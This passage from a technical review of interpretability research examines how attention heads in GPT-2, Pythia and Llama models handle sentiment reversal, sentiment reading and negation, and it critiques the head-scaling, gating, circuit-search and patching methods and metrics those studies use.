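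The head's attention weights stay the same. With $a_p$ for its weight on position $p$ and $W_O$ for the matrix that maps values back into the stream, its output changes by

$$(\alpha - 1)\,a_p\,V_p\,W_O$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 therefore leaves the model unchanged, 2 doubles the contribution from that token, and 0 would remove it. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the contribution's sign. If L10H1's contribution to $\Delta T$ from the token "good" is −0.8, an $\alpha$ of 2 makes it −1.6 and an $\alpha$ of −2 makes it +1.6, so a suppressing head becomes an amplifying one. Nguyen and colleagues note that earlier studies used only positive factors, and they propose negative ones for tasks with two opposite labels.

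Strictly, a factor below −1 inverts a vector and lengthens it, though they describe this as inverting the sentiment and then strengthening it. If L10H1 copies "good", the inverted vector makes "good" less likely but need not favour "bad" over any other word.

In GPT-2, they scaled L7H5 at the target label and, separately, L10H1 at the valenced word. For each head, they used every power of two from 1 to 1,024 as a scaling factor, along with the corresponding negative values from −2 to −1,024. They measured the average $\Delta T$ and the success rate for all three prompt types.

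Scaling L7H5 by larger positive factors raised both measures, as did scaling L10H1 by negative factors. The opposite changes lowered them. $\Delta T$ levelled off once $\alpha$ was large enough. In Pythia-410M, the researchers found the same pattern when they scaled L13H10, which carries the label, and L17H9, which they believe preserves the original sentiment. They report no intervention on Llama-3.2-1B.

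These results support the roles that attribution assigned to the heads, but they are less independent of the attribution scores than they may seem. Nguyen and colleagues chose L7H5 and L10H1 for their direct scores, which were the most positive and most negative. If a head's reading of the label raises $\Delta T$, more of the same vector should raise it further, and the inverted vector should lower it. The experiment also shows that later layers do not cancel the effect, and that it is strong enough to change which of the two words ranks higher.

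### What very large factors do to the model

On the example prompt, L7H5 gives "Negative" 0.57 of its attention. Doubling the value vector has the same effect on what the head draws from that token as raising the weight to 1.14, which is impossible in normal operation because the weights add up to 1. With an $\alpha$ of 1,024, the equivalent weight is about 584. L10H1 gives "good" a weight of 0.54, so a factor of 2 also takes it past 1. Negative factors correspond to negative weights, which attention cannot produce. Every setting except the baseline is therefore outside the heads' normal range on this prompt. Of the factors from 0 to about 1.75, which would keep L7H5's equivalent weight on "Negative" between 0 and 1, the experiment includes only 1.

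Normalisation probably explains why $\Delta T$ levels off. Let $c$ be what the head writes from the chosen token and $r$ the rest of the final stream. If we ignore the learned weights and constant, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives

$$\Delta T(\alpha) = \frac{\langle r + \alpha c,\ d\rangle}{\sigma(r + \alpha c)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\langle c, d\rangle}{\sigma(c)} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

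As a hypothetical example, suppose $r$ has a projection of −3 onto $d$ and a $\sigma$ of 2, $c$ has a projection of 0.5 and a $\sigma$ of 0.25, and $r$ and $c$ are uncorrelated.

| $\alpha$ | Projection before rescaling | $\sigma$ | $\Delta T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| 8 | +1.0 | 2.8 | +0.4 |
| 64 | +29 | 16.1 | +1.8 |
| 1,024 | +509 | 256 | +2.0 |

From 64 to 1,024, the head's contribution grows sixteenfold, but $\Delta T$ barely changes because the divisor grows almost as fast. The limit depends only on the direction of $c$, not on $r$.

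In the real model, $r$ also changes with $\alpha$, because later layers respond to the larger vector. But each layer normalises its input too, so the later layers' outputs cannot keep growing with $\alpha$ as the head's own contribution does. At the largest factors, the result should therefore depend mostly on whether the head's reading of the label is aligned with $d$, which direct attribution already measures. Small factors would show more about how L7H5 works with later layers.

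For this reason, a control with randomly chosen heads is also important, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report one. With an $\alpha$ of 1,024, a head that gives the label only 0.01 of its attention would have an equivalent weight of about 10. If its vector happened to point slightly along $d$, scaling it could raise $\Delta T$ above zero even though the head normally contributes almost nothing. Scaling other heads at the label would show how unusual L7H5 is, and scaling L7H5 at "movie" would show whether the effect depends on the label.

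Such controls are practical. Kadem and Zheng describe a study by Basile and colleagues (2025), who suppressed 32 heads linked to toxic language and reduced toxic output by 34–51%, considerably more than by suppressing random heads. In other experiments, the same researchers used factors of only −1 and 5. (The review is not always reliable about individual heads. It describes L9H9 in GPT-2 as working against the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it supports it.)

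### Changing two heads at once

If L7H5 and L10H1 acted independently, amplifying one and inverting the other should work better than either change alone. Nguyen and colleagues made both changes together, using factors of the same size and opposite signs. The combination did no better than amplifying L7H5 alone.

They explain this by the order of the layers, since the effect of amplifying L7H5 carries forward to layer 10 and reduces the influence of L10H1 there. Their map of head contributions under the combined change has a colour scale from −4 to 4, compared with −1 to 1 for the unmodified model, so the intervention affects more than two heads.

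Normalisation could shrink L10H1's influence, most likely by changing its query at the last "is", because the input to layer 10 at that position now consists largely of L7H5's output. If L10H1's attention to "good" fell from 0.54 to 0.001, its equivalent weight would be only about −1 even with a factor of −1,024, compared with 584 for L7H5.

An extreme vector could disrupt L10H1's query whatever it represented, so this experiment cannot establish that the label normally reduces copying by L10H1. A better test would be to amplify L7H5 by a factor such as 1.5 and record L10H1's attention to "good".

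### Rewriting film reviews

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the intervention works when the model writes a whole sentence. They put sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, into the instructional prompt and ended it at the second label, as in "Positive: Such a good movie. Negative:". GPT-2 then wrote the rest.

They scaled only L7H5. The target label is always in a known place, but the valenced word can be anywhere in a review, so they could not choose a position for L10H1. They used factors from 1 to 1,024 and measured the flip rate and the edit distance. The flip rate is the share of outputs to which a sentiment classifier gives the opposite label. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the output.

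In GPT-2, the intervention raised the flip rate from under 50% to over 90%, while changing the edit distance by less than 10%. In Pythia, scaling L13H10 raised the flip rate from 60% to over 90% and changed the edit distance by less than 20%.

The large gain in flip rate is the best evidence that the heads carrying the label can influence more than the choice between two adjectives. It is weaker evidence that the model rewrites reviews well, because Nguyen and colleagues report edit distance only as a change relative to the unmodified model's outputs, which may already have been far from the originals. If GPT-2 normally changed 10 tokens of a 12-token review and the intervention raised this to 10.5, the increase would be only 5%, but neither output would be a minimal edit.

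Neither measure detects broken language. Counting each word as a token, "such a good movie" is four edits away from both "a truly awful film" and "bad bad bad bad", and a classifier could well label both outputs negative. Repetition is a concern when the intervention adds a vector hundreds of times its normal size to the stream at every new word. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention may have side effects, but they do not measure fluency.

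### When other components compensate

Scaling can exaggerate a head's role, but ablation tends to understate it, because other components may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Wang and colleagues removed all the main heads that copy names in GPT-2. These heads had the strongest direct effects in favour of the right answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the strongest direct effects after the removal and called them backup heads. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like the main heads, while the others had done different things, such as copying both names equally. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a model and so rewards robustness.

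Normalisation can cause self-repair without any backup head. Removing a head's output often lowers $\sigma$, so normalisation scales up the outputs that remain. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect by ablating L11H10 in Pythia-160M. Only the final normalisation comes after this head, because the head is in the last layer and Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel, but the model still repaired part of the damage.

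Comparing ablation with direct attribution helps to detect compensation. Suppose L7H5 has a direct score of +0.8, but $\Delta T$ falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated. Later components must have offset the other 0.6. If $\Delta T$ fell by 1.5 instead, much of the head's effect must pass through later components. Both effects can occur together and offset each other, so a drop of exactly 0.8 would not rule them out.

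GPT-2 has more opportunity to compensate for ablating L7H5 than for ablating the late heads, because four full layers follow layer 7. After L10H1, only the layer 10 MLP, layer 11 and the final normalisation can respond. If ablation showed a small effect for L7H5 and a large one for L10H1, that would not be enough to conclude that preserving "good" depends more on L10H1 than changing the sentiment depends on L7H5, since later layers might have compensated for the loss of L7H5.

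### Sorting heads by what the task needs

Ablating heads one at a time misses combinations, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together instead. They multiply the output of each head by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, keep the model's own weights fixed, and fit the gates to minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} s(G_{l,h})$$

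The first term is small when the gated model gives high probability to the right text $y$ after the prompt $x$. In the second term, $s$ is a clipped inverse sigmoid, which increases with the gate.

Without the second term, a gate might stay near 1 because the head is useful or because its setting makes no difference. The researchers therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point. A positive $\lambda$ nudges gates towards 1 and gives $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ nudges them towards 0 and gives $G^-$. A useful head stays on in both fits, a harmful one stays off in both, and one that makes no difference is on in $G^+$ and off in $G^-$.

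| Role | Score | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | $G^-$ | $G^+ = 0.98$, $G^- = 0.95$: score 0.95 |
| Interfering | $1 - G^+$ | $G^+ = 0.04$, $G^- = 0.02$: score 0.96 |
| Irrelevant | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | $G^+ = 0.97$, $G^- = 0.03$: score 0.94 |

Facilitating and interfering heads resemble amplifying and suppressing heads but are defined differently. L10H1 is a suppressing head because of what it writes directly to the output. It would be an interfering head only if the model did better without it, after the rest of the model had compensated and with the other gates at their fitted values. The gating method never amplifies or inverts a head, so it avoids the extreme states that large values of $\alpha$ produce, though setting a gate to 0 is still a zero ablation.

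Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about syntax, common sense and mathematics. With a minimum score of 0.5 for each role, an average of 63.0% of heads were irrelevant for syntax and 64.6% for common sense. For mathematics, 39.0% were irrelevant and 52.6% were facilitating. Switching heads on and off in order of their scores changed the probability of the right text as predicted.

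They repeated each fit with ten random seeds, and the roles of individual heads turned out to be unstable. Their smallest model was Llama-3.2-1B, which Nguyen and colleagues also studied:

| Task | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every fit | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2% | 72.1% | 0.2% | 57.2% |
| Common sense | 3.9% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
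| Mathematics | 38.3% | 81.1% | 0.4% | 26.0% |

For syntax, the second and fourth columns add up to more than 100%, so at least 29% of heads qualified as both facilitating and interfering, presumably in different fits in most cases. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. This is true of the gated model, where many heads are switched off, but this doesn't establish that roles change in the same way in ordinary use, when every head is on.

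Nam and colleagues used a variant of the method to study six word tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including producing antonyms. They prompted the model with either ten examples or an instruction such as "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning". They fitted gates on five of the tasks to make the model fail with one kind of prompt and succeed with the other, then tested the gates on the sixth. When the sixth task was singular and plural, gates that preserved learning from examples left accuracy at 92% with examples but reduced it from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Reading a task from examples and following an instruction therefore seem to depend on partly separate heads.

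The roles did not separate as well for antonyms, which are missing from both the list of tasks that held up with instructions and the list that held up with examples. The heads that produce an opposite may overlap with those that recognise the request for one. Nguyen and colleagues could not have detected this overlap, because their instructional prompt contains the whole contextual prompt and the model can get the task from either. Using an instruction without the labels would separate these two sources.

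### Whether a task has only one circuit

More than one circuit may pass the same ablation test. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for the task with Mary and John that kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference of 3.56 when everything outside it was ablated. A simpler version, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the right name, came closer to GPT-2's score, missing it by 0.1 rather than 0.46. A closer match to the model's score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is more complete.

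Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. Removing random sets of heads affected both about equally. But they also searched for the worst case and found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, so the full model must have used components that the circuit lacked.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternative circuits. They worked with the edges between components, of which GPT-2 small has about 32,500 in their scheme. Their search rewarded a set of edges for being small, for solving the task by itself and for leaving the rest of the model unable to solve it. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

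For the names task, this yielded one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and just 11 edges appeared in all of them. The researchers found similarly low overlap between pairs of circuits on eight other benchmark tasks.

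In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the second circuit works when nearly everything else is switched off, but this does not show that it can do the job alongside the other components, or that the model normally relies on it. When they removed the first circuit, the remaining model chose the right name in 46.2% of cases, about as often as guessing would, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Their results therefore do not fully support their claim that such circuits are active side by side in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage.

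Their smallest circuit has only three edges, which run from the input to MLP 0, from there to the values of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. Alone, it chose the right name in 86.7% of cases, which is surprising because L10H7 works against the right name in the full model. A likely explanation is that the head's query and key receive no input in this circuit, so its attention should be spread fairly evenly. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the scores of the words it reads would lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. If so, the head does the same thing as in the full model, but with the opposite effect on the answer.

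Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Losing one edge already breaks the path, so the second edge must matter through other routes.

The number of circuits a search finds also depends on how strict its success criterion is. Chen and colleagues tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two criteria. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when a circuit only had to pick the right name, and 34.0% when it had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for all words. Part of the variety therefore comes from testing only which of two words ranks higher, and the success rate that Nguyen and colleagues use is equally lenient. Searching repeatedly for sentiment circuits that match the full model's probabilities for all next words, with a penalty on overlap between circuits, would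 show whether L7H5 and L10H1 keep appearing.

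## What the same heads do when sentiment is read or negated

Three of the five heads that stand out when GPT-2 reverses the sentiment of a sentence also matter when it only has to recognise that sentiment. Two of these, L10H1 and L10H4, work against the right answer in the rewriting task and in favour of it in the recognition task, although they seem to do much the same thing in both.

### How GPT-2 reads a film review

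In their recognition task, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a review, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", followed by "This movie is", which the model had to complete with a word of the same sentiment. They averaged the logit difference over five positive answers, such as "great", and five negative ones, such as "terrible".

Path patching with reviews of the opposite sentiment tested each head's effect on the output. Patching any one of four heads reduced the logit difference by at least 5%. L10H1 and L10H4 read from the adjective and the verb, here "horrible" and "hated". L8H5 reads mainly from the second "movie", which carries no sentiment of its own, and L9H2 reads from both "movie" and the adjective.

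If L8H5 uses "movie", earlier components must have written the review's sentiment there. Path patching with L8H5 and L9H2 as receivers identified L7H1 and L7H5. At the second "movie", both heads attend mainly to the adjective and the verb. Replacing their output to L8H5 and L9H2 shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. A lower threshold added three weaker heads: L6H4, which also writes sentiment at "movie", L9H10, which reads it there, and L11H9, which reads the adjective and the verb directly.

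The circuit therefore has nine heads and two routes by which sentiment reaches the last word, one directly from "horrible" and "hated" and the other through "movie". Tigges and colleagues looked almost exclusively at attention heads, so the absence of MLP layers from this circuit does not mean those layers are unimportant.

To check the circuit as a whole, the researchers patched it at the adjective and the verb with activations from reviews of the opposite sentiment. This reversed 97% of the predictions and moved the logit difference by 75%. Patching only one direction in those activations, which they call the sentiment direction, reversed 58.3% of the predictions and moved the logit difference by 54.8%.

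If 100% means a complete reversal, as in the researchers' other results, a 54.8% change moves the average logit difference just past zero, which explains why only a little over half of the predictions flipped. The single direction accounts for about 73% of the circuit's effect on logit difference (54.8 out of 75).

### The sentiment direction

The stream's projection onto the sentiment direction is high for positive words and low for negative ones. The simplest of the methods that Tigges and colleagues used to find this direction takes the stream $x$ at a set $P$ of positive adjectives and a set $N$ of negative ones, and subtracts one average from the other:

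$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} x_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} x_n$$

Four other methods appear to give roughly the same direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five methods' directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means that two directions are identical. None of the five had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

Similar directions could still be irrelevant to what the model writes. To test this, the researchers changed the stream along $v$ alone. With $\hat v$ for $v$ scaled to length 1 and $x_{\text{other}}$ for the stream in a text of the opposite sentiment, the patched stream is

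$$x' = x - \langle x, \hat v\rangle\,\hat v + \langle x_{\text{other}}, \hat v\rangle\,\hat v$$

Suppose the stream has two numbers, $\hat v$ is (1, 0), "good" is (3, 5) and "bad" is (−2, 4). Patching "good" gives (−2, 5). The first number now matches the first number of "bad", while the second, which could represent anything else about the word, is unchanged.

The most effective direction came from distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the answer as much as possible. In Pythia-1.4B, patching along this direction reversed every prediction on the template reviews and 53.5% on real ones, compared with 0% and 0.6% for a random direction. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overfit the templates because it searches for the largest effect, but its success on real reviews makes this less of a worry.

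The sentiment direction represents the sentiment of text the model has read, whereas the logit-difference direction $d$ in the rewriting task measures which of two words the model is about to write. In the rewriting prompt, the two directions should indicate opposite sentiments at "good" whenever the model goes on to write "bad". GPT-2 may represent the label "Negative" along the sentiment direction. This is untested, but it is plausible because feature 318 of MLP 0 is active both on that label and on ordinary negative words.

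### Sentiment stored at neutral words

In the film-review circuit, the model stores sentiment at the word "movie". Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif and found it more clearly in Pythia-2.8B, using short stories about two people invited to a gala. In one sentence, Jack "loves parties, and joins them whenever possible", and in another, Carl has the opposite preference. The story breaks off after "Jack feels very", and the model must complete it with either "excited" or "nervous". Several important heads attend to the comma after "parties" in the sentence about Jack.

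To measure how much the punctuation matters, the researchers replaced value vectors (what heads pick up from a token) with those from a story with the preferences reversed. They kept all attention weights fixed so that the heads could not attend to different tokens. Replacing the values at the words before the punctuation lowered the logit difference by 38%. Replacing them at the commas and periods alone lowered it by 37%, and replacing all of them lowered it by 75%. About half of the effect came from punctuation.

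Sentiment stored at the periods matters more when the preference is further back in the text. The researchers added irrelevant text after each preference, such as a description of someone's hat, and compared the effect of patching the periods with that of patching the phrases before them. With no added text, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

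They also tested real film reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, almost half the drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing the entire stream at the commas with an average had almost the same effect, lowering accuracy to 81%. Most of the information at the commas that matters for this task therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

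Whether patching the punctuation or the phrases has the larger effect depends on the model. On the stories, punctuation had a much larger effect than the phrases in Mistral-7B (100% against 16%), but the phrases had the larger effect in Gemma-2B (68% against 42%).

In the rewriting prompt "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is ___", GPT-2 could similarly store the first sentiment at the period after "good" and the new one at the second "movie". Nguyen and colleagues' attribution scores cover only what a head writes at the last "is", so they would leave out anything L7H5 writes at the second "movie". Their scaling experiment would include it, unless they scaled only at the last position, because multiplying what L7H5 reads from the label changes its output at every later word that attends to the label. Part of that experiment's success may therefore come from sentiment stored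 at words before the last "is".

Of the two suppressing heads, L10H4 is more likely to use such storage. On the example prompt, L10H1 puts 0.92 of its attention on "good", the label and the start marker, while L10H4 puts 0.59 there and 0.41 on other tokens.

### The two lists of heads

The comparison below uses the published lists of heads for the two tasks. It does not come from an experiment that tested the same heads on both.

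| Head | When GPT-2 reads a review | When GPT-2 rewrites "good" |
|---|---|---|
| L7H5 | carries sentiment from the adjective and verb to "movie" | carries the label to the last word; amplifies |
| L10H1, L10H4 | read the adjective and verb; support the right answer | read "good"; suppress |
| L9H7, L10H7 | not on the list | read "good"; amplify |
| L6H4, L7H1 | carry sentiment to "movie" | not named |
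| L8H5, L9H2, L9H10 | read stored sentiment; support the right answer | not named |
| L11H9 | reads the adjective and verb; supports the right answer | not named |

An overlap of three heads is more than chance would usually produce. All the heads on both lists are in layers 6 to 11, and five heads drawn at random from those layers would include at least three of the nine film-review heads about once in 80 draws. However, both prompts end in "This movie is", and the researchers selected both sets of heads for their effect on the scores of adjectives. Some of the overlap could reflect this shared wording rather than a general role in processing sentiment.

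L10H1 and L10H4 have the most consistent roles. In both tasks they read a positive or negative word and push the answer towards the same sentiment. This helps the model sum up a review but interferes when it has to reverse the review's sentiment.

The film-review task also gives some evidence about what these heads write. Their scores in the rewriting task could mean that they only repeat "good" or that they raise the scores of positive words in general. The preprint by Tigges and colleagues lists 85 adjectives for building reviews, and only 10 of them are also among the answers. If a review used "dreadful", which is not an answer, a head that raised only the score of that word would not affect the measure. L10H1 and L10H4 passed the 5% threshold, so they probably also raise the scores of other words with the same sentiment, though this depends on which adjectives the researchers used for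 the circuit.

L7H5 is harder to describe because it reads different things in the two tasks. In both, it may carry sentiment forward from a recent word, whether that word is a label or part of a review. It cannot respond equally to every such word, because in the rewriting prompt it attends mainly to "Negative" and hardly at all to "good". A prompt such as "Negative: This awful movie is" would help test whether the head attends to labels or to the latest sentiment word. If L7H5 moved its attention from "Negative" to "awful", reading the label would be a special case of carrying recent sentiment forward.

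L10H7 may still be active on the film reviews even though it is not on that list. Tigges and colleagues selected heads whose replacement made the model worse at giving the right answer, so they would have left out a head that worked against that answer. L10H7 would be such a head if it lowers the score of "horrible" because that word has already appeared.

Similar behaviour in two tasks does not establish that a head does the same job in both. In *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don’t Transfer*, Quirke (2026) studied three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and selected heads that met three common criteria for assigning a role: the behaviour depended on the head, the head's output encoded it linearly, and restoring the head after ablation restored the behaviour. Patching these heads' activations into a different prompt routinely failed to transfer the computation.

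L10H1 would be a good candidate for this kind of test. One could take its output at the end of a negative review and insert it at the last "is" of the rewriting prompt. If the head writes sentiment in a form that both tasks use, "bad" should become more likely relative to "good", and L10H1 should become an amplifying head in that run.

### Negation and the Negation Effect Score

To read "not good", a model must combine two words, and GPT-2 seems to start doing this in its early layers. Tigges and colleagues traced a neuron in layer 3 that responds to "hesitate" after a negation. L1H0, one of the heads that contributed most to this response, attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if it is "not", but not if it is "always". They also measured the negated word's projection onto a sentiment direction they found by clustering. In 27 short examples of negation, this projection changed sign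 between the first and tenth layers in 96% of cases.

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, searched for the heads responsible for negation in GPT-2 small. They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word or phrase such as "not", "never" or "cannot". For an affirmative beginning $a$, its negated version $n$ and a target word $t$, they define the Negation Effect Score as

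$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

A negative score counts as correct and a positive score as a failure, which seems to invert the usual reading. Suppose $a$ is "Paris is the capital of", $n$ is "Paris is not the capital of" and $t$ is "France". If the probability of "France" falls from 0.50 after $a$ to 0.065 after $n$, the score is +2.04. This counts as a failure even though the model has made the false statement much less likely.

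The researchers' sentences about capitals have an average score of 2.04 and a reported failure rate of 100%. If the targets are words like "France", "not" made the target less probable in every pair, by a factor of about 7.7 on average. Sentences about vehicles have the lowest failure rate, 24.57%, because "not" usually made the target more probable. The researchers do not list the target words, so their interpretation could be right for some templates. In many sentences, neither a positive nor a negative score would be correct, since nothing in "Tom likes" or "Tom does not like" determines whether "pizza" should follow.

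The sensitivity measure used by Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing two words. Let $y_+$ be the right answer without the negation and $y_-$ the right answer with it. A model is sensitive to the negation in a given pair if adding it shifts the balance towards $y_-$:

$$\log\frac{P(y_- \mid n)}{P(y_+ \mid n)} > \log\frac{P(y_- \mid a)}{P(y_+ \mid a)}$$

Rearranging the terms gives

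$$\mathrm{NES}(y_+) > \mathrm{NES}(y_-)$$

A high score for the original answer is therefore evidence that the model is sensitive to negation only if the alternative scores lower. If "not" made every country equally improbable after "capital of", both scores would be high even though the model had not learned which answer to exclude.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity from accuracy, which requires $y_-$ to end up ahead. On their negated prompts, Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive in 97.4% of cases but accurate in only 50.5%, so it nearly always moved in the right direction but often not far enough.

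### L5H11, L4H4 and the "rescue"

To test heads, Al Mofael and colleagues used 1,340 sentence pairs about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They took the output of one layer or head at the end of the affirmative sentence's opening and inserted it into the model's run on the negated one. Layers 4 and 5 produced the largest increases in the score. The most influential heads, notably L5H11 and L4H4, were mostly in layers 4 to 6.

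By the researchers' formula, an increase in the score means a drift away from the affirmative sentence for most pairs, although they interpret it as a drift towards it. The intervention changes only the negated run, so the score can rise only if the target becomes less probable in that run. Replacing the whole negated run with the affirmative one would make the two probabilities equal and the score zero. The average score for ability sentences was 0.96, so intervening on a head that carried the difference between the two runs should normally lower it.

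They next set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero, and the score rose. A higher score means the target became less probable after the negation, which is usually read as a stronger response to "not".

Finally, Al Mofael and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs from the affirmative run into the ablated model and called this a rescue. A rescue normally restores what the ablation removed, which here would be the heads' outputs from the negated run. Inserting affirmative outputs is a second intervention, and it pushed the score further up, away from its starting point. They had described a return towards the starting point as the sign that the heads are responsible, but they interpreted the move away from it as a sign that the heads are sufficient to introduce an affirmative bias.

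They also suggest that these heads favour affirmative statements, so removing them helps the model respond correctly to "not". This explanation fits the usual reading of the ablation but conflicts with their main claim that ablation weakens the response to negation. It also doesn't explain the "rescue", because adding more affirmative signal should have made the target more probable.

They repeated the test on xNot360, a set of 360 pairs of more natural sentences. The average score was 0.762 before the intervention, 0.755 after ablating eight heads and 0.764 after the "rescue". The fall of 0.007 corresponds to a change of about 0.7% in the target's probability and is opposite in direction to the result on the ability sentences. It is too small to show that the heads have the same role in natural text.

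Ablating random heads as a control had little effect, while ablating the selected heads raised the score for all five forms of negation. L5H11 and L4H4 therefore seem to affect what GPT-2 predicts after these phrases, but the results do not show that these heads process negation. Neither head is on the lists for reading or rewriting sentiment.

Larger models provide better evidence that heads can respond to "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?". In Gemma 3-12B, several heads, including L31H13, attend less to words like "Spain" in the negated question and so give less support to "Madrid". Other heads attend more to the words that specify the kind of answer, and MLP neurons favour a particular alternative, such as "Paris". By contrast, "not"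 mostly makes little difference to how the main GPT-2 heads behave in the rewriting task.

### Why the studies point to different layers

Al Mofael and colleagues report that GPT-2 processes negation in layers 4 to 6. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) instead reports that the model detects the sentiment of words in layers 0 to 3 and adjusts it for context, including negation, mainly in layers 8 to 11. Hatua patched whole layers rather than heads, and measured the effect with a linear classifier trained to predict sentiment from the model's final layer, where it reached 95% accuracy.

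In the experiments on individual words, he swapped activations at a positive or negative word and found the strongest effects in the first four layers. For context, he used 8,000 sentence pairs covering 14 kinds of change, such as negation, sarcasm and intensifying adverbs. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. (He sometimes gives the number of kinds as 15, apparently because he counts one of them, the contrast between conditional and actual statements, among both the early and the late peaks.)

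The position of the patch could produce much of this contrast. Suppose layer 7 of GPT-2 moves the sentiment of "good" to the last word. Patching the residual stream at "good" would work before layer 7 but not afterwards, because the information has already moved. Patching at the last word would have no effect before layer 7 and a full effect from then on. The first experiment would peak early and the second late, even though the important step is in layer 7 in both.

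Hatua does not state which positions he patched in the context experiments. If he patched the position that the classifier reads, patching the final layer would replace the classifier's input directly. A large effect there would show that the information had reached that position by layer 11, but not that layer 11 had combined "not" with "good".

His data support this explanation. The 14 kinds of change include plain swaps, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", which do not change the context. These swaps also had their largest effect in layer 11, although single-word swaps peaked in layer 0 in the first set of experiments. The difference between word sentiment and context therefore cannot fully explain the pattern.

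The table lists the main differences between the GPT-2 studies:

| Study | Task | Where the researchers intervened or measured | Measure | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatua, words | classify sentiment | the positive or negative word | classifier on the final layer | 0–3 |
| Hatua, context | classify sentiment | not specified | classifier on the final layer | 8–11 |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | continue a negated sentence | end of the sentence's beginning | probability of one word | 4–6 |
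| Tigges and colleagues | sum up a review | second "movie" and last "is" | logit difference | 6–11 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | reverse sentiment | last "is" | logit difference | 7–10 |

Several of these results are compatible. A model has to represent a word's sentiment and then move that information to the end of the prompt before late heads can use it there. Al Mofael and colleagues could also find heads in layers 4 to 6 that direct attribution misses, because patching includes effects that pass through later layers. If their target is the verb in "cannot jump", their prompts end with the negation itself, so the information about "not" is already at the final position. A separate problem is that the Negation Effect Score can change for reasons unrelated to negation.

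In the larger models, the effect of negation depends on the token position examined. In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation first affects words such as "the capital of", most strongly in layers 8 to 11, and reaches the last position mainly through other words in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the last position had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues likewise found that attention first combines "not" with the word it negates and that middle layers then carry the result to the last position.

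After that, some late heads in these two models favour the answer that would be right without the negation, much as L10H1 and L10H4 favour "good" in GPT-2. Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. With the best layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B.

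## Whether style changes show the same division

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 identify attention heads that matter for emotional tone, toxicity or literary style. None sorts these heads into those that amplify a style change and those that suppress it, which is the division Nguyen and colleagues made for sentiment. The closest evidence for such a division concerns neurons in MLP layers, where the pattern is uneven.

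### Why no pair of words will do

*Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) pairs the informal "Sorry about that." with the formal "I apologize for the inconvenience caused." The difference between the logits for their first words, "Sorry" and "I", would be a poor measure of formality, because a casual reply could also start with "I", as in "I messed up". The second sentence is formal because of "apologize", "inconvenience" and the longer construction together, and "Please accept our apologies" is just as formal but shares no words with it.

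Keeping the meaning fixed is also harder. Lai and colleagues turned the two sentences into vectors that represent their meaning, and the cosine similarity was only 0.447, although one sentence is an acceptable rewrite of the other.

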